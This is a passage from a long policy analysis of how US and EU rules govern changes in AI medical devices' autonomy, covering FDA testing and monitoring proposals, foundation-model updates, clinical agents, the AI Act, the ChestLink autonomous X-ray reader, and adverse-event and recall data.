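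This design works well against drift within a conversation. In an insulin program built this way, the language model collects the patient's morning glucose readings, and the protocol calculates a dose from them within limits the clinician set in advance. Even if the conversation drifts, only the protocol can change the dose, as long as the designers also stop the language model from suggesting its own. The company can test the protocol exhaustively because the same readings always give the same dose.

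The conversation can still cause harm. If the patient says "one eighteen" and the model records 180, the protocol will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. The clinician may not notice, because the record will look consistent.

A later version could also use the language model instead of the fixed rules to choose the dose. The patient would hear the same voice and answer the same questions, and might never know about the change. The company would almost certainly have to file for it.

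### Testing before sale

To evaluate devices with open-ended inputs, the FDA is considering an approach modeled on how physicians qualify. Medical schools cannot test a student on every patient she will see, so they test a range of abilities and then supervise her practice. A device would similarly go through benchmarking (standard tests without patients) and then clinical confirmation.

Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, including recognizing emergencies, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. The communication element covers whether the device encourages automation bias. Clinical confirmation ranges from running the device on old patient records to a randomized trial. Shadow deployment falls between these, with the device running in a real clinic but nobody seeing its outputs. The company would test the finished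 product as users will get it, because a safe foundation model, the general-purpose AI system underneath, can still become an unsafe device if the company configures it badly.

The FDA suggests that a device might have to perform as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice." In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the agency also distinguishes between testing a clinician and device together as a "human-AI team" and testing the device in a fully autonomous workflow. The choice would depend on the intended use.

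That distinction could be very useful to anyone trying to detect a gain in autonomy. Suppose a program is right 85 percent of the time alone, and a clinician using it is right 95 percent of the time. If the FDA authorizes the program based on the 95 percent figure, a hospital that later drops the clinician cannot rely on that result. Publishing both figures would show the hospital how much accuracy it would lose. Shadow deployment would supply the 85 percent figure, but it could not show how clinicians would respond to the outputs, because they don't see them.

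The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies that software has general, humanlike ability, and would prefer tests of the specific tasks a device performs. The objection has some merit. Examiners can infer a good deal about a physician from a few tests because they have long experience with which human abilities tend to occur together, but they have no comparable experience with language models. Lenz raises a more basic problem. A company is supposed to derive a device's pass marks from its design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for software whose outputs vary.

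### Trading certainty for monitoring

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describe three possible parts of a monitoring program:

- **Repeated benchmarking.** The company periodically runs the tests again and compares the results with thresholds set in advance.
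- **Clinician review of samples.** Clinicians read a selection of real inputs and outputs.
- **Drift monitoring.** The company looks for declining performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or parts of the model.

Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A study before sale tests one version on one population, often months before launch, and paying for it can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted and continues as the software changes. The firm sells services to companies that would benefit from the trade, but its argument about changing software is sound, because a study of a version that no longer exists is of limited use.

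The main drawback of monitoring is that harm is found after patients have suffered it. As in Utah's pilots, small samples can also miss rare errors. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one out of 1,000, it will do so about 100 times a month. Clinicians who read a random sample of 200 conversations a month would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing an example in any given month. They would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

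The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. Software could read every conversation, which would largely solve the problem of sample size. But someone would have to evaluate the supervising software too, as the FDA acknowledges. Two systems built on the same foundation model might well miss the same errors.

The trade makes more sense for some parts of the grid than for others. Discovering an error late does much less harm when the error is in advice about poison ivy than when it is in starting a clot-dissolving drug. Supervised devices look like better candidates than autonomous ones because a clinician may catch what the tests missed. The danger is that the FDA would be relying on the clinician in place of evidence, while the clinician might be trusting the device because the FDA had authorized it.

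None of the three kinds of monitoring would directly show whether this was happening. Repeated benchmarking would give the same scores whether clinicians read the outputs carefully or not at all. A sample of inputs and outputs could show that a chatbot had started to name doses, but it would also have to include what the clinician did next to show whether anyone checked the dose before the patient took it.

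Lenz doubts the trade will happen soon. She thinks the FDA may need new legal authority for some of the postmarket ideas. She also thinks its quality-system rules may need updating, because they currently require a company to retest a released product when its design changes, and a generative device could get worse without a design change. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

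### When another company updates the model

Many generative devices run on a foundation model that belongs to another company. An update to that model may change the behavior of every device built on it. The FDA's rule on new 510(k)s is poorly suited to a change that the device maker did not make and may not know about.

The FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for the finished product. It asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in a foundation model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract could require the AI company to give notice of updates. The device maker could also keep using a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one, although the AI company may eventually stop supporting old versions. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests to catch unannounced changes.

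After an update, the device maker could repeat the benchmarks from its original submission. Depending on the change, it might then need only to add a note to its quality records, or it might need FDA authorization before releasing the new version. A change control plan could cover some updates in advance. Hall Render's lawyers see a tension because such a plan has to specify changes that the device maker often cannot foresee.

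An update can increase a device's autonomy even if it also improves accuracy. Suppose the old model answers 90 percent of questions about insulin correctly and usually declines to name a dose. The new one answers 95 percent correctly and, because its developer has trained it to be more helpful, names a dose whenever someone asks. A test of medical knowledge would show the gain in accuracy, but only a test of how often the device gives instructions would show that it had moved along the activity axis. The device maker therefore needs to repeat its scope tests after every update and treat a rise in directive answers as a change, even when all the answers are right.

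The FDA suggests that AI companies could give reviewers more information by voluntarily submitting confidential master files on their models. A file might cover the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing everything in it. Filing one would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

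The weakness is that AI companies have little reason to take part. A large developer may earn only a small share of its revenue from medical devices, and a master file would expose it to questions from a regulator that does not otherwise oversee it. Innolitics suggests a file could help a developer win business from device makers. That might persuade some developers, but the device makers whose supplier declines could be the ones that most need the information.

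### Agents

An agent is a generative system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Many agents in health care book appointments or write notes, and the FDA may not regulate these as devices. An agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action could be a device. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation, and how tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard they must meet.

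Errors accumulate when an agent carries out a chain of steps. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps without an error only about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). An early mistake, such as opening the wrong patient's record, can also make every later step wrong, even if the agent carries out those steps perfectly.

A human check at the end of an AI agent's work can leave its earlier decisions unreviewed. Suppose an agent reads a patient's record, decides which results matter, leaves a kidney test out of its summary, rules out two diagnoses, picks a drug and drafts the prescription. If a doctor approves the prescription after judging only the drug and the dose, the agent's earlier decisions take effect without anyone reviewing them.

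According to Innolitics, one of the proposed benchmarks checks whether an agent recognizes errors in the tools it uses and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. This is a sensible minimum, but much depends on which actions count as irreversible. An agent cannot undo a diagnosis once other doctors have relied on it, though it can cancel an order for a blood test.

### Who should watch the devices

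The FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

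The AHA (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, wrote to the FDA in December 2025, before the paper appeared, about the related question of how to measure AI devices' performance in practice. According to 24x7 Magazine, the AHA asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules, and address the lack of infrastructure and resources for monitoring. A small rural hospital, for example, is unlikely to employ anyone who could tell whether a language model has changed.

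Industry and physicians have disagreed about whether the FDA needs new tools to regulate generative AI. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the 2024 advisory committee meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency could already regulate the technology adequately before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The American Medical Association has called for oversight based on risk. Patients also commented on the 2026 paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

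The providers are right that manufacturers should monitor accuracy. Manufacturers can run thousands of tests, compare results across hospitals and fix the problems they find, while a hospital can do very little of this. But a manufacturer cannot easily see that a clinic has stopped checking a chatbot's advice, or that the clinic's nurses now have to follow that advice. Only the clinic knows who should review each output, how long the reviewer has, and what happens when the reviewer disagrees. If manufacturers alone were responsible for monitoring, they could report excellent accuracy for a device that clinicians no longer supervised.

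## European rules on modified systems and changed purposes

Under the EU's AI Act, hospitals will have to follow the instructions for using an AI system and appoint capable people to oversee it. A hospital that changes the system enough will take on the manufacturer's obligations. Most of these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021 and covers devices with and without AI.

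### Device classes and changes under the MDR

European governments leave most device reviews to notified bodies, which are private certifiers that governments designate and companies hire. A company needs a notified body to sell a class IIa, IIb or III device, but usually not for class I, the lowest-risk kind.

Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the decisions it informs. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most software that informs no such decisions and does not monitor bodily functions is in class I.

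Like IMDRF's four categories of impact, the rule is based on how much harm a decision could do, regardless of who makes it. A company could therefore remove the radiologist without moving its product to a higher class.

For a class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the prescribed conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb software, it approves the company's quality system and examines a sample of the product files, and the company must report planned substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. A company that turned a reading aid into an autonomous reader would be changing the product's intended purpose, the European counterpart of intended use, and would need new clinical evidence and almost certainly a new assessment.

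Older products face a stricter rule. Devices certified under the directives that the MDR replaced can stay on sale for a transition period if their makers do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. According to guidance from MDCG, a group of national device regulators, notified bodies can no longer issue certificates under those directives. A company that makes a significant change therefore needs full MDR certification, which gives it a reason to avoid such changes to older software.

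### The AI Act's test for modifications

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has its own test for changes to high-risk systems. The certification company Kiwa explains in *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6* that coverage by both laws is linked to whether a device needs a notified body's assessment. Most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses it. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification." *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definition in Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the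 original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose covered by that assessment. Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with the hospital that already uses it.

The EU treats changes planned in advance much as the FDA does under a change control plan. If a provider specifies how a learning system will change, and the notified body assesses this at the start, those changes are not substantial modifications. The provider must also describe them in the instructions, so a hospital should know what to expect. RAPS reports that EU guidance from June 2025 applies the same principle to the MDR, so a planned change should not count as a change to the certified device either.

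The two laws have separate tests for unplanned changes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* notes that a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under the MDR, or vice versa. For example, a company that redesigns its screen and makes the override button harder to find might judge the change minor under the MDR but still have to treat it as substantial under the AI Act, because it affects human oversight.

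The definition, read literally, would also let a provider plan a change of purpose, including removing the radiologist. González and colleagues think the European system excludes this, as the American one does. Either way, a notified body would have to assess the autonomous version before agreeing to it, so the company would gain little except timing.

### Human oversight and monitoring

The provider and the hospital share responsibility for human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

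The word "authority" could matter in cases like that of Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who needed a doctor's permission to override a sepsis alert. A European hospital with the same protocol could hardly name the nurse as the person overseeing the alert. It could name the doctor, but would then have to show that the doctor had enough support to oversee it.

Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of outputs that people must check. The Act is more specific about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. The Act has no similar rule for unread scans.

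Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyze performance data, including some from deployers, throughout a system's life. Hospitals must monitor the system too. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The system's logs must record events that could help identify a substantial modification. A well-designed log could show, for example, that reports had started to go out without anyone opening the images.

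### When a hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these would apply if a hospital set up a general-purpose language model to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. It would not apply to a certified reading aid, which is already high-risk, so someone would have to show that the hospital had made a substantial modification to it. The Act is therefore clearer about a hospital that adapts an ordinary chatbot for medical use than about one that puts a medical device to a more dangerous use.

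### What applies now

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule | Status for medical devices |
|---|---|
| MDR classes, certificates and change rules | In force |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
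| High-risk requirements, hospital duties and the deployer-turned-provider rule | From August 2, 2028 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification, and post-market monitoring | Formally applicable since August 2, 2026, with little practical effect before 2028 |

The last row is odd because legislators postponed the rule that makes a device high-risk but did not postpone all the rules that depend on it. Guides written before the amendment often give August 2027 as the starting date for devices.

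Medical devices were nearly exempted from most of these duties. In March 2026, two committees of the European Parliament proposed moving them to a part of the Act where the main high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations, and that the replacement safeguards would depend on later legislation with no guaranteed date. The final deal kept devices under both the Act and the device rules. MedTech Europe, a trade association that had wanted a single route through the device rules, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had received an exemption and medical devices had not.

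The European Commission can still limit AI Act requirements for medical devices where the MDR already protects people at least as well. It has until August 2, 2027, to specify where that is the case. The articles it can limit include Article 14, on oversight by design, and Article 25, on deployers who become providers. It cannot limit Article 26, so the hospital's own duties would remain.

The gap is bigger for systems already on the market when the rules start. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules will cover them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that installed a reading aid in 2027 and stopped having radiologists read its normal films in 2029 could argue that the design was the same and that the AI Act did not apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but it is unclear whether an ordinary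 public hospital counts as a public authority.

### ChestLink

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained CE marking in 2019 for ChestEye, which detects 75 findings on chest X-rays, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra, an imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026. In March 2022, Oxipit announced the certification of a separate product, ChestLink, which issues final reports without a radiologist on X-rays that show no abnormalities, according to DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022). ChestLink sends an X-ray to a radiologist unless it classifies it as normal with high confidence.

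The certificate puts ChestLink in class IIb and describes it, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting." That wording does not mention working without a radiologist, and "computer assisted" could easily describe software that helps one. A hospital would have to read the instructions for use to learn what ChestLink may do alone.

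Oxipit ran ChestLink at several pilot sites for more than a year before certification, with people supervising its reports. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* gives the company's results: more than 500,000 X-rays, 99 percent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors.

This is a far larger trial run than the first stage of Doctronic's pilot in Utah, which covered 250 patients. Sensitivity here is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software holds back for a radiologist. If half of the 500,000 X-rays were abnormal and the 99 percent sensitivity applied to all of them, ChestLink would have called about 2,500 abnormal X-rays normal. Perhaps none of those errors mattered to a patient, but that depends on who checked them and what counted as clinically relevant.

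Later studies supported the company's main claim and showed more clearly how much work the software could do alone. Oxipit (2022) reports a sensitivity of 99.8 percent and no missed critical findings in a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays. Specificity was 36.4 percent, the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared. AuntMinnie reports that in a Danish study it cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays, or 28 percent. Those 120 were only 7.8 percent of all the exams because most of the patients had something abnormal.

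ChestLink's effective autonomy therefore depends heavily on the patients:

effective autonomy ≈ share of X-rays that are normal × share of normal X-rays the software clears

In a British study described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians judged 37,048 of 82,761 X-rays normal, or 45 percent. With that mix of patients, ChestLink would report 13 percent of all exams alone at the Danish clearance rate and 16 percent at the Finnish one. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* gives a range of 15 to 40 percent of daily reporting, but at the Finnish rate ChestLink could not reach 40 percent even if every X-ray were normal.

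A hospital that started using ChestLink for routine checkups as well as for sick inpatients could double the product's effective autonomy without changing the software or going beyond its certified purpose. This is much less worrying than removing a radiologist from an advisory product, because the company tested autonomous reporting and obtained certification for it. The hospital would still need enough people to check a sample of the additional unread reports.

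### A reading aid that files its own reports

Suppose a European hospital has a certified reading aid that drafts reports, and its instructions require a radiologist to read every film. To save time, the hospital lets the software file reports by itself for films it finds normal. The hospital now has something like ChestLink, but without ChestLink's certificate or its year of supervised testing.

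The MDR may already impose a manufacturer's obligations on the hospital. Article 16 applies them to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. The hospital could argue that the manufacturer's documents define the purpose and that it is only using the device off-label. That argument is plausible if only the staffing has changed, but weaker if the hospital has altered the software.

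The MDR also partly exempts hospitals that make devices for their own patients, but a hospital has to justify why no equivalent product on the market could meet those patients' needs. That would be difficult while ChestLink is on sale.

Once the AI Act's rules apply, the answer will depend on how the hospital bypasses the radiologist:

| How reports go out unread | Does the hospital become the provider? | Does it break its duties as a deployer? | Would the FDA require the hospital to file? |
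|---|---|---|---|
| It reconfigures the software to sign normal reports | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| A script in the records system signs them | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Radiologists sign without looking | Probably not | Unclear | No |

The first row is the easiest case because the hospital has changed both the system and its purpose. In the second, the hospital would point out that a substantial modification is "a change to an AI system," and that the reading aid has not changed. A regulator could answer that the Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, and that the script removes one of those conditions.

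A deployer can change a system's purpose, because otherwise the rule about deployers who do so could never apply to anyone. The hospital would therefore go too far if it added that a deployer cannot change the purpose because only the provider can define it.

The regulator may not need to win that argument in the first two rows, since the hospital has plainly ignored the instructions. The third row is harder because the hospital has appointed qualified radiologists and told them to read every film. A regulator would have to show that the radiologists lacked necessary support, for instance because they had ten seconds for each film.

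American law gives regulators far fewer grounds to act, since the hospital would usually have nothing to file and has no general federal duty to follow the device's instructions. In Europe, the same hospital could face two sets of manufacturer's obligations and, from 2028, could also be in breach of its own duties. But European regulators, like the FDA, would first have to find out what the hospital had done. The hospital does not have to announce that it has stopped reading normal films unless it accepts that it has become the provider.

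### Cost, unclear thresholds and hospitals' capacity

González and colleagues describe reapproval as slow and extremely expensive, especially for small start-ups, which may delay updates longer than they should. In July 2023, only seven of 35 notified bodies in one survey offered an audit within a year. The wait may be shorter now, but a hospital that had to certify its own version of a reading aid would still compete with manufacturers for an audit.

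MDR certificates also expire after five years, even if nothing has changed. MedTech Europe (2026) wants to replace them with certificates that don't expire, combined with periodic reviews based on risk. This could be an improvement if the reviews examined how hospitals use the product. Otherwise, Europe would lose one of the few occasions when someone has to re-examine a device that its maker hasn't changed.

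MedTech Europe also asks for a clearer distinction between the changes a manufacturer can make on its own and those it cannot. The request is reasonable because the AI Act does not specify how much a change must affect compliance to count as a substantial modification. González and colleagues found a related gap in the rules for updates, which did not define when a company must retrain a failing model or who should notice that it is failing. The threshold is even less clear for changes in autonomy. If radiologists go from reading every normal film to reading nine in ten, the definition does not settle whether that is a substantial modification.

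Few hospitals could meet a provider's obligations. They would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software whose code and training data they have probably never seen. The original provider would have to cooperate and share technical information, but the hospital, as the system's new provider, would carry the main responsibility. Most hospitals would probably keep their radiologists or buy a product certified to work alone. That would be good for patients, provided that the radiologists kept examining the images.

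A hospital can train its staff and give them time, so the duties in Article 26 are more realistic, but they may not last. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate proposal to revise the MDR that would move devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission would write AI requirements into the device rules instead. Those rules mainly address manufacturers, so unless the Commission also carried over deployers' duties, European hospitals would lose their clearest legal obligation to keep a capable person in charge of the software.

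## What post-market surveillance records and what it misses

In the United States, a hospital's main duty to the FDA after it buys a device is to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Post-market surveillance, the collection and review of information about a device once it is on the market, relies heavily on such reports. A hospital that stops checking a program's results has nothing to report under this duty until a patient is hurt, and even then someone has to connect the injury with the missing check. From August 2028, European hospitals will have to monitor the high-risk AI systems they use.

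### From an injury to the FDA's database

In January 2019, a patient's HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart, came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show how the FDA's reporting system handles such events.

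The rules are in 21 CFR Part 803:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
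| Manufacturer | Any of these, if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |

Importers have similar duties. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. Doctors' offices do not have to report at all, and hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

HeartFlow's report went into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, as an injury. The company then investigated and found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the device did not cause the harm. That seems too strict, since the regulation lists user error among the possible causes of a reportable event. The report is one of the more useful in the database for studying human oversight, but the analyst's mistake appears only in the written account, so a researcher who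 counted event types would miss it.

The FDA said it planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with AEMS, a single system that also covers drugs, vaccines and food. Device reports will lose some of the codes used to classify adverse events in the move, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). AEMS should make reports available sooner, but they will still lack any details that the people filing them left out.

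### Where a missing check could appear

A MAUDE report lists the device, the manufacturer, the type of event, and the dates of the event and the report. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* also describes two free-text fields, one for what happened and one for the manufacturer's comments and follow-up. No field is specifically for recording whether a person checked the software's output before anyone acted on it, so any mention of this will probably be in the free text.

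Other fields could provide clues, but reporters often leave them blank. Babic and colleagues compared reports on AI devices with those on devices in general:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

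By the paper's own counts, the second figure for AI devices is closer to 65 percent, still much worse than for other devices. The missing locations matter most here because, without them, regulators can't tell whether ten similar injuries happened at one hospital, which would suggest that the hospital had changed how it used the software, or at different hospitals, which would point to the software itself.

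The hypothetical chest X-ray tool shows how easily a case could go unrecorded. Suppose the radiology department now reads routine films only when the tool flags them, and one unread film shows an early tumor, which the tool is not designed to detect. A year later, the patient coughs up blood and goes to a different hospital, which finds advanced cancer.

The second hospital may never see the old film. If it does, its doctors will probably blame the first hospital for not reading it, and may not know that software was involved. If the first hospital learns of the case, it must decide whether the device may have contributed to the injury, and it could reasonably argue that the tool worked as labeled. If it reports the case anyway, the manufacturer will test the tool and find no malfunction. The database would contain one injury with no location, and perhaps a note that no radiologist had read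 the film.

If a radiologist had glanced at the film and signed the report, even that sentence would be missing. The case would look like an ordinary misreading, which doctors have no reason to report as a device problem.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and linked them to 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance. About 91 percent of the reports describe malfunctions. Another 84 describe injuries and two describe deaths, though in both deaths the family said or implied that the device was not to blame.

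Two products account for 63 percent of the reports. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, sometimes incorrectly, and the other is a home glucose monitor. Some of the glucose monitor reports involve user errors, such as using expired test strips. A reporting system built for hardware can capture these problems.

Only two of the 943 reports carry the product code for stroke triage software, which flags blocked brain arteries. One report was for a malfunction and the other for an injury. They cannot be a full count of the failures, given the FDA's 2022 letter and the blockages that such software missed at two hospitals. The sample excludes De Novo devices, including the original Viz LVO, but the FDA had cleared many others under the same code.

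A short list of reports is weak evidence that a product is safe, and a long list may only mean that the manufacturer reports diligently. There is also no record of how often people use each device, so the counts can't be converted into rates. One platform for monitoring patients' heart rhythms remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, though someone easily could have been.

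More fundamentally, Babic and colleagues point out that a report about one patient cannot show whether the software's probabilities are accurate. If the software gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients that same 80 percent chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong.

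A loss of human judgment is hard to see for the same reason. A radiologist who spends two seconds on one film may have seen that it was normal. If radiologists spend two seconds on half of all films for a year, the department has changed how it makes decisions, but there may be no single film that anyone would report.

Babic and colleagues would require manufacturers to file an update for each quarter in which a device's training data or conditions of use changed significantly. This could capture a hospital's decision to stop reading films if "conditions of use" included who reviews the output. But the manufacturer would have to know about the decision, and the researchers accept that it will not know about every change. They also note that the database does not track how often technicians or analysts make mistakes, or how people and AI devices affect each other's work. This omission is serious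 because they cite an earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021 in which user errors were particularly likely to cause harm.

### Recalls

If reports or a company's own tests reveal a dangerous fault, the usual remedy is a recall. A software patch that corrects a health risk can count as a recall, even if the product stays in hospitals. Companies start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

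*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3 percent, based on a November 2024 search of FDA records. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A spokesperson for the federal health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but the article gives no competing count.

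Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to lost or delayed functions. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. The study had no category for users who relied on a device too much, and it left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. If a company noticed that doctors were accepting results without checking them and added a confirmation step without calling it a recall, the study would not have counted it.

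Post-market surveillance does record some problems with how people use AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and sorted the problems by type. Among the recalled devices, the most common type was "usage," meaning someone had not used the device as its manufacturer expected. It applied to 12 of the 43, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for wrong or unexpected output.

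Regulators collect some information about use, but the usage code is broad enough to cover both an expired test strip and a doctor who trusts a stroke alert too much. The code shows only that someone had reported a usage problem with the device, not that the problem led to the recall. The paper's summary goes further than the data when it says that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls." After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from no increase to a more than tenfold increase.

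The same data suggest that both databases miss many device faults. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in MAUDE or the European records. Some reports may have gone unmatched because names differed, but the companies probably learned of many of the faults in other ways.

### Follow-up studies

The FDA can also require a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale. For a high-risk device, it can make the study a condition of premarket approval. Such conditions rarely affect imaging AI, which seldom goes through premarket approval, but the FDA can also require monitoring of De Novo devices, as it did for Sepsis ImmunoScore. Section 522 of the device statute lets it order surveillance of certain moderate- and high-risk devices, for example when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

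Manufacturers seldom fill the gap voluntarily. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Searches of trial registries and journals will miss some studies, but not enough to change the conclusion. Hillis and colleagues point out that even the research showing that stroke triage software speeds up care came from academic interest, not a regulatory requirement.

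Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data, so that someone would have to review the device again by a set date. The data would need to cover how hospitals used the device. Otherwise, a company could run its software on a new set of stored X-rays, confirm that its accuracy had not fallen, and renew the clearance of a product whose results radiologists had stopped checking.

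### The FDA's 2025 questions and what followed

In 2025 the FDA asked how companies and hospitals measure AI devices in practice. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until December 1 of that year, had six groups of questions:

1. Which measures of safety, effectiveness and reliability people use, and over what period.
2. What tools and staff they have for monitoring, and how they divide the work between experts and software.
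3. Where the data come from, and how people deal with gaps in them.
4. What prompts a closer assessment, and how people respond when performance declines.
5. How clinicians' habits affect performance over time, and which designs or training keep use safe.
6. What else helped or got in the way, including costs, incentives and privacy.

The fifth group of questions comes closest to addressing who makes the decisions, but it treats clinicians' behavior as something that might affect a device's performance. A hospital could answer truthfully without mentioning that a device had become much more autonomous, if its accuracy had not changed. The FDA did not ask how many outputs take effect before a person has judged them.

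The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main trade group, did not raise the loss of human checks either. It complained that the reporting system offers only three categories (malfunction, injury and death) and suggested adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is used on. These fields would help detect performance drift but would not show that a human check had disappeared.

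The association also asked the FDA to confirm that any monitoring standards would not apply to exempt decision-support software, arguing that hospitals often need such tools for only a few months. The request is sensible for a vaccine reminder. But the exclusion would also cover products that are exempt partly because clinicians can check their advice, and nobody would monitor whether clinicians actually check it.

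Since then, the FDA has asked about monitoring again in its discussion paper on generative AI and has paid for research. In September 2026, the agency gave Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a way for several language models, acting as a jury, to evaluate the quality of AI-written radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) gives the project's scale as one million exams. With little extra work, a hospital that uses AI to draft reports could also count how many drafts radiologists sign unchanged and how quickly they sign them.

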